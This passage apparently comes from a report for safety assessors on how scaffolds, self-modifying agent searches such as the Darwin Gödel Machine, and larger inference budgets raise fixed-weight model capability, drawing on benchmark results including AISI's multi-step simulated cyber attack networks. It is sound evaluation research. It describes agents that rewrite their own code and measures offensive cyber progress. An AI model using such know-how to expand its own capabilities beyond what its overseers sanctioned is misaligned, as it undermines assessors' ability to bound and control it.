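People wrote all the scaffolds described so far, but a coding model can also write one. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, tests each change on a benchmark instead:

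1. The program keeps an archive of coding agents, all using fixed weights, and begins with one simple agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent reads records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it.
4. The program tests the new agent. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

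Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better agent later. The series of agents that led to the best one for software faults included two such drops in score.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places two later programs in the same line of work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by how well each agent's descendants have done. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent more evidence before each change, such as its attempts at several tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task.

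| Program | Model solving the tasks | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
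| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The figures for the Huxley-Gödel Machine come from Liu and colleagues, who gave it the same starting agent and testing budget as their own program.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements seem mostly to have caught up with what engineers already knew how to do. Its first agent was kept basic so that improvement would be easy to see. It had a command line and an editing tool that could only show or replace whole files. One improvement was an editing tool that could change a few lines at a time, which human-designed scaffolds already had. Another was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, which uses more computation. On SWE-bench, the final agent was about as good as the best open scaffold designed by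 people, but worse than the best closed ones.

These programs also choose the best of many agents by testing them repeatedly on the same tasks, which favours agents that were lucky or that happen to suit those tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gain of 10 points on SWE-bench Verified is six more repairs out of 60 tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few independent searches to know how much the results vary. The gain of 42 points on Polyglot is too large to dismiss as luck or a fit to the test tasks.

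Tests on benchmarks other than the one a scaffold was developed on are more convincing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent for SWE-bench also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot did. Its Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold added 10 points on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lowered the score by 3.4 points. Some improvements therefore transfer to other tasks, but a scaffold's score on the original tasks is a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

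The scaffolds also worked with other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 45.0% to 75.0% when Liu and colleagues ran it in the scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine had developed for SWE-bench with Qwen. However, the starting scaffold may have suited DeepSeek's models badly. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 50.0% in the starting scaffold on tasks that were mostly chosen to represent the whole benchmark. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used mini-SWE-agent and solved nearly as large a share of the 45 hardest tasks, though the two studies may have used different releases. A plain loop with a command line, such as mini-SWE-agent, might therefore have delivered much of the same gain.

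Many organisations could run searches like these. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench and needed only API access to its models. The Mendel Gödel Machine took 40 hours on Polyglot with eight high-end chips. An organisation could therefore start either search after an assessor had certified the model's weights. An assessor can't record a final scaffold for a system like Live-SWE-agent, because each task may produce a different one.

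### Whether current models hold much unused ability

If a program can more than double a model's score by rewriting the software around it, today's models may be capable of much more than anyone has seen. People who hold this view note that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people later found in it. Companies still put more effort into the next model than into exploring the current one. People who hold this view give little weight to the fact that nobody can name the missing abilities now, because they expect better methods to reveal them. To find those abilities now, an assessor would need to be better at elicitation than researchers will be in several years.

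The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the ability that is easy to reach, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer. When a current model fails to understand an unfamiliar program, the mistake often looks like poor reasoning, which a scaffold can't do much about. Detailed instructions may help, but someone has to write them for each task, and part of the ability then comes from that person. People who hold this view often accept that models may do worse than they could on messy work that is hard to check. They suggest assuming, as a rough upper estimate, that a model could do as well on such work as on the tasks it was trained for.

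One way to test these views is to see whether a newer model still benefits from the kind of scaffold that helped an older one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train the model itself to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors. If this training works, scaffolds that supply the same abilities should add less over time.

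Results on software tasks mostly fit that prediction. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 with three altered versions of Claude Code: one without the file-editing tools, one without the command line and one from a year earlier. With each version, the number of the 45 hard problems the model solved was within one of its total with the unmodified version. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model even though token use nearly doubled. METR saw no major gain from Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet either, so the scaffold may never have added much for later models to absorb.

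Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). This is partly arithmetic, because a model that does very badly in one or two scaffolds gets both a lower average and a wider spread. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 65.1 in its best scaffold and 25.9 in its worst. Without that model, the correlation was still −0.67. But even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, the share of tasks completed in full was 9 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst.

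In other tests, newer models still gained a lot from scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues tried the Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was newer than the model used in the search. Claude's score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than the older model's, so the newer model still benefited from a good editing tool and repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in any of these studies, gained 37 points from a different harness.

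GPT-6 Astra's gain suggests that training can also make a model depend on its scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to have their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that removes it creates conditions unfamiliar to them. Liu and Han cite a related finding that models fine-tuned on work from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. A newer model may therefore lose a lot in a worse scaffold even if it gains little from a better one. The greater danger for an assessor is then that the test used a scaffold the model was never trained for, rather than that somebody will later invent a much better one.

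Switching to another general-purpose scaffold would probably do little to improve today's leading models at software repair. Developers train models heavily for that work, and scaffolds have been compared most carefully on it. There is much less evidence about the fields that worry safety assessors most. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 21.2 on the biology tasks in SciWorkBench when run in Claude Code and 36.5 when run in Codex.

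## Longer computation on each task

Some of the AI co-mathematician's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro probably came from its larger computation budget. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can give a system more computation, without access to the weights and often without new software. An assessor who stopped every attempt early would not have seen what the extra computation can add.

### Three ways to use a larger budget

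A system can use a larger budget on one longer attempt. The model writes more reasoning before it answers, or takes more steps in its scaffold, which gives it time to test its work, find a mistake and try another approach. A long attempt usually needs compaction or a similar method to keep the history within the model's context window.

A system can also make many separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

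$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a probability of $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who tried the same task five times would have a 90% chance of seeing only failures.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance of solving every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87% of them. It might also always solve one task in fifty and never solve the others, in which case 100 attempts would add nothing. Most benchmarks are probably between these extremes, so a tester needs the success rate on each task to predict what more attempts would achieve.

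A system that makes many attempts at a task usually has to submit one answer, and selecting it can take more computation. The system can submit the most common answer, as Medprompt did, or the one a model scores highest. If a program can test answers, the system can keep trying until one passes. The system can also hold a vote on each step of a long task instead of on the final answer.

### Recognising a correct answer

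The 87% is only useful if the system, or the person using it, can tell which attempt succeeded.

Voting often fails to select the right answer even when some attempts reach it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many of the problems, the model reached the right answer, but only rarely. If 2% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win the vote.

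A test that accepts or rejects each candidate can find a rare right answer, but most tests make mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that these mistakes limit what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose that a model writes a correct program with probability $p$, and a wrong program that passes the tests anyway with probability $f$. If correct programs always pass, and the system keeps trying until something passes, the program it submits is correct with probability

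$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

With $p$ at 2% and $f$ at 1%, more attempts make the system more likely to submit something, but they can't raise the share of correct submissions above two thirds. With $f$ at 4%, the limit is one third.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on short programming tasks. They had each model write many programs for every task, used the benchmark's ordinary tests to accept or reject them, and then ran a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. As a result, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

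They also calculated the best number of attempts if each wrong program did some harm. It was often fewer than ten, even when computation was free, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number could be zero.

The tasks were simple, the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Better tests would raise the limit, and in formal mathematics the limit disappears because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Repeated attempts should therefore help most with the skills that are easiest to train by reinforcement learning, since both need a reliable way to check the answer.

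### Land's search with judges

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) tried to find rare correct answers without a reliable way to check them. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid and submit up to two guesses. Many rules fit the examples but fail on the new grid, so checking a rule against the examples isn't enough to show that it's right.

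Land's system works in three steps:

1. Models produce up to 29 candidate answers. They work separately, some in text, some with images of the grids and some by writing code. If the early candidates agree strongly, the system skips the rest.
2. Three judges, which are also language models, each read the reasoning behind all the candidates in a single prompt and choose the best two.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second gets one. The system submits the two grids with the most points.

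ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land had not seen. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. On the easier puzzles of the original ARC-AGI-1, where the candidates more often agreed early, the system scored 94.5% at $11.40 per puzzle.

The judges accounted for 13% of the total cost. On the 120 public puzzles, they picked seven more correct grids than a simple vote would have, a gain of less than 6 percentage points even if every grid came from a different puzzle. Voting over the same candidates would therefore probably have kept most of the 18.7-point lead, and the variety of the candidates seems to have mattered more than the judging. Land also found that asking models to refine earlier answers made results worse, because the candidates became too similar. On one public puzzle all 29 candidates were wrong, so no selection method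 could have helped.

Land built the final version with both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Preview, so some of the gain may come from combining models with different strengths. But Land, an independent researcher, developed the system in a few months and didn't need access to either model's weights. A company that had certified both models could not have tested this combination in advance.

### What larger budgets add

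The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied larger token budgets across several kinds of work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment covered five of the benchmarks and used six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times in the same simple scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Results for the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, came from earlier AISI work with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

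These budgets count both what the model reads and what it writes, including the history it rereads at every step, so an attempt that uses 10 million tokens contains far less than 10 million tokens of new work. The scaffold compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens.

The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first right answer. In the other half, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer and prompted the model to improve it or try something else. An attempt also ended if the model kept submitting the same answer.

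McFadyen and colleagues then compared each model's score at the budget other testers usually allow with its score at the study's largest budget. The gains are in percentage points, averaged across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain when told if answers were right | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
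| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to large programs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With both kinds of attempt combined, the gain averaged about 12 points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1 on TerminalBench, and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On the first two benchmarks, the gain varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it is based on only 12 public problems, each worth more than 8 points, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

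The small gains on software tasks are consistent with the larger gain in AISI's own summary of this work, because the two start from different budgets. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the usual range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The summary starts at 1 million, near the bottom of the range for TerminalBench and within it for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement therefore happens inside the range that testers already use.

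That makes the 1-point gain on TerminalBench less reassuring than it looks. Testers usually limit these tasks by time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted the longest limit into tokens to get the 7.3 million figure, but the median limit is only 15 minutes. On most TerminalBench tasks, an ordinary test probably stops much closer to the bottom of the range, where a larger budget would still help a good deal. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

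HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget adding almost nothing, since every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a system can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model answering a medical question has no such check. But the study used only one simple scaffold without tools for this benchmark, so a larger budget might still help in a different setup.

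### What newer models do with the extra tokens

With large budgets, newer models scored higher than older ones on nearly every benchmark. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible improvements. A newer model might solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two attempts succeeded, to exclude tasks solved once by luck.

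The newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, including harder ones, and by solving them more reliably. The estimated probability that a model could solve a task of average difficulty at all rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest on AISI's hacking exercises, but by only 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark in this comparison except HealthBench.

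Token savings were less consistent. On the hacking exercises, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for the tasks it could solve, but there was no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These are averages, and AISI reports that a newer model did worse than its predecessor on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A fixed token budget can hide some of the difference between an old model and a new one. If both models run out of tokens on the hardest tasks, they both fail, even though the new one might have succeeded with more. An assessor who keeps the same budget from year to year gets comparable scores, but may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

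McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 41.7% of questions, and at least one of ten shorter attempts solved 60.6%. The advantage of ten attempts was about 6 points on TerminalBench and under 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Dividing the tokens does little harm on exam questions because they need only short attempts. Software repairs need long attempts, and on SWE-Bench Pro ten attempts did not beat one until the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens.

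The newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This suggests that newer models are better at correcting a mistake within an attempt and have less need to start again.

### Which gains depend on being told the answer is right

Telling the model whether its answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25.2 points from the first submitted answer to the best result when the model was told, and by 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, a smaller but still significant difference. On the other three benchmarks, this feedback made no significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded. A model working on FrontierMath or TerminalBench can run code to test its ideas, which may be why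 it needed the feedback less.

But the gains without feedback also relied on an answer key. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. A user without the key would have to choose among the answers. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, which is encouraging for users but needs a larger test.

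The comparison between one long attempt and ten short ones has the same limitation, because a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a user who couldn't recognise the right answer would not get the full 19-point gain.

So many submissions could also have inflated the scores if the grader accepted wrong answers, a problem Stroebl and colleagues described. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues rechecked a sample with two stronger models and found that GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. These errors would make the scores slightly too low, so they can't explain the gains.

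A tester has to decide how much feedback to allow. Feedback on every answer is realistic if the eventual user can test each answer, as a programmer or a mathematician with a proof checker can. For an open question that only an expert could judge, the 15.5-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably overstates the improvement a user would get, and even the 8.3-point gain may overstate it.

### Larger budgets in cybersecurity tests

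AISI's evidence for large budgets is most extensive in cybersecurity. In all the results McFadyen and colleagues reused, the scaffold signalled when the model had completed a task, so these tests can't show how much of the gain depended on that feedback. But success in many of these tasks is easy to recognise, because the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. On the 71 exercises that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

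The largest budgets were used on simulated networks, where a model has to complete a long sequence of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on one network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22. On a second network, a simulated industrial control system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

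Those results soon became outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

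AISI nevertheless limits its regular measurements on shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limited measurements understate what the models can do. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set AISI described in May would take an expert 12 hours. AISI's time horizons are for an 80% success rate, whereas METR's main measure uses 50%.

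A test with a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and the result can look like a lack of ability. For each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI looked for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, and found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. As a rough guide, a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour needs millions, and one that takes a week needs billions. AISI describes the relationship as proportional, though on these round numbers the tokens increase faster than the time.

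### What an attempt costs

A single attempt is usually cheap. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, attempts at its cybersecurity tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attempt at the 32-step network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $80. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for some hard ones.

The cost per success is a more useful figure, because most attempts at a hard task fail. Irregular calculates it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 2% succeed, a success costs $500 on average. The cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because almost every attempt runs out of tokens. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

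If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, equal gains require more and more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that would require another 100 million.

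Assessors also have to pay for many attempts at many tasks. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $10 each, would cost about $3,550 for one model. A laboratory or a government can afford this. Tasks that take a person weeks would be harder to afford, because by AISI's rough guide they would need billions of tokens per attempt. AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict the results of runs with large budgets, but it has not yet shown that this works reliably.

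Cost may limit how people use these gains. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. At its most economical task length, each model cost less than the chart's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each cost about $0.40 an hour, and o3 cost about $40.

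The cost rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord concludes that some of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that users could not sustain, and that practical use will lag increasingly behind the headline results. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the true costs of OpenAI's models could be several times lower.

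Epoch AI replies that Ord compared only models that were at the frontier when released, so his estimates leave out later falls in cost. Reaching a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI admits that the decline could slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models responsible for part of it.

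*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks over time and found evidence for both positions. The price of reaching a given score has fallen very quickly, but much of the progress in the highest scores has required more expensive models.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that agents' costs can rise without the agents becoming less economical. A task that takes a person twice as long would normally need about twice as many tokens, so its cost as a share of the human cost would stay the same. Only a rise in that share would support Ord's concern. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but this is a guess, because its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord's estimates are at least based on measurements, though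 only from a single chart.

Prices could also rise for a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing capacity could make the most capable agents more expensive, especially on long tasks, while ordinary users move to smaller models that soon catch up.

Ord's comparison with wages matters less for a safety assessment than for a business. A company replacing routine work needs an agent to be cheaper than its staff on thousands of tasks, but someone who wants one dangerous result may need only one success, and might pay far more than $350 an hour for it. High costs would limit how many people could do this, but assessors still could not safely ignore the ability.

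New models also account for part of the fall in costs that Epoch AI estimates. Its FrontierMath example compares o4-mini with GPT-5.2, which has different weights and would need its own assessment. If a certified model's weights stay the same, the price of an attempt falls only as chips and the software that runs the model improve. A cap on new models might therefore slow the fall in costs, but it would not stop users from buying more computation for the models they already have.

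## Whether the underlying model sets a ceiling

If users can keep buying computation for a model whose weights never change, it matters whether the improvement eventually stops. Pachocki's defence of a cap on pretraining assumes there is a limit. Fixed weights might limit a system in principle, however much memory and time it has. They might limit it in practice, given the methods people know how to use, or only limit what anyone can afford. They almost certainly don't limit it in principle, but it is easy to read too much into the proofs.

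### What fixed weights can compute in principle

A language model that reads a limited amount of text at a time has only a finite number of possible inputs, so it can't carry out every computation by itself. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a memory outside the model removes this limit. He took Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, left its weights alone and built a loop around it:

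1. A program fetches the next prompt from the memory and fills in any stored values that it refers to.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a short line of text.
3. The program looks in that line for assignments, such as an instruction to set a memory cell to 1, and carries them out. One of them selects the next prompt.
4. The loop repeats until the next instruction is "halt".

Schuurmans then wrote prompts that make the loop imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any program that any other computer can run, once the program is on its tape. He chose a machine with 15 internal states and two symbols. One state ignores the symbol, so the loop needs only 29 different prompts. He ran all 29 with randomness switched off, and the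 model replied correctly each time. That completed the proof, because every computation on this machine, however long, is a sequence of those 29 replies.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a language model with no external memory, as long as its chain of thought can grow without limit.

These proofs need unlimited memory or unlimited text, and they require very little of the model. A lookup table with 29 entries could replace Flan-U-PaLM in the loop, and the system would still be universal. For that system to design a vaccine, somebody would first have to write a program that designs vaccines and put it on the tape, and the ability would come from that program, not from the table. Even the 29 replies were hard to get in 2023. Schuurmans failed with some other models, and he never got reliable replies to instructions that included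 an "otherwise".

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how much transformers, the design behind essentially all large language models, gain from writing out intermediate steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the depth of its calculation stays the same however long the problem is. Some simple problems seem to need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers allows, such as deciding from a list of one-way streets whether a driver can get from one junction to another.

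| Reasoning steps allowed for an input of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Not the street problem, and not every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| About $\log n$ | Possibly a little more, but still not the street problem |
| About $n$ | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| About $n^2$ | The street problem as well |
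| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that theorists class as efficiently solvable by an ordinary computer |

Several of these limits depend on unproven conjectures that most theorists believe. The positive results assume an idealised transformer, whose numbers become more precise as the text gets longer and whose layers differ slightly from the usual design. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and warn that small choices in the setup can significantly change what a transformer can compute.

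Each positive result shows only that suitable weights exist for the task, not that training would find them or that a particular certified model has them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a power of $n$ would usually be impractical. Their results still give assessors a good reason to let a model reason before it answers, since a test without reasoning could miss whole classes of problems that the model can solve.

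However, reasoning can't supply missing facts. Liu (2026) proves a simple version of this in *LLM Capability Limits*. If two equally common situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, the system will be right half the time on average, no matter how long it computes. For example, more computation won't help a model tell which of two unlabelled samples is infectious, but a laboratory result could. Here the system's information sets the ceiling, and a new tool can raise it without any change to the weights.

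### Small errors on long tasks

Real systems also make mistakes, which the proofs leave out. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose that the system tries every step three times and goes with the majority. If each try is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

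$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.9997, and $0.9997^{1000}$ is about 74%. Tripling the computation has turned almost certain failure into probable success, with the same weights. More tries go further still:

| Tries per step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 3 | 74% | Practically none |
| 5 | 99% | 0.005% |
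| 7 | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model misreads a particular step the same way every time, the majority answer will also be wrong, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail. The task also has to divide into steps whose answers the system can compare, and the model has to be right more often than not. If it is right 40% of the time and always makes the same error otherwise, a majority vote among three answers is right only 35% of the time.

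The 0.004% figure is in some ways too pessimistic. A programmer who makes a mistake at step 300 can run the tests, find the fault and fix it, and so can a coding agent. The calculation fits tasks where nobody notices an error until it is too late to fix.

### A million steps with a small model

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier research had found that leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero as disks were added.

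The system, called MAKER, uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. It works like this:

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The system throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
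4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

If only two answers ever compete at each step, the chance of completing $s$ steps with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For short replies, the model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. MAKER solved it without an error.

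The system depends on each call to the model doing very little. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly, so the votes are split among them. With a model that is right 99% of the time, assigning 1,000 moves to each call instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Errors were not fully independent. In the first two votes, more steps had two wrong answers than expected by chance, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The rule for discarding replies helped reduce these correlated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Badly formatted replies often indicated the same problem.

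Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and tested only execution. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The researchers also knew in advance what counted as a step. Every step was about equally easy, and a few lines of text held all the information needed for the next call. Research and software engineering seldom divide so neatly. The team also tried a version in which the model decides how to split the problem, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way or would take too much computation to divide.

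Their formulas can also be used to compare stronger and weaker models. The table shows what each would need for a 95% chance of finishing the same puzzle, again assuming that only two answers compete.

| Chance that one reply is right | Lead required | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | About 21,000 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | No number is enough |

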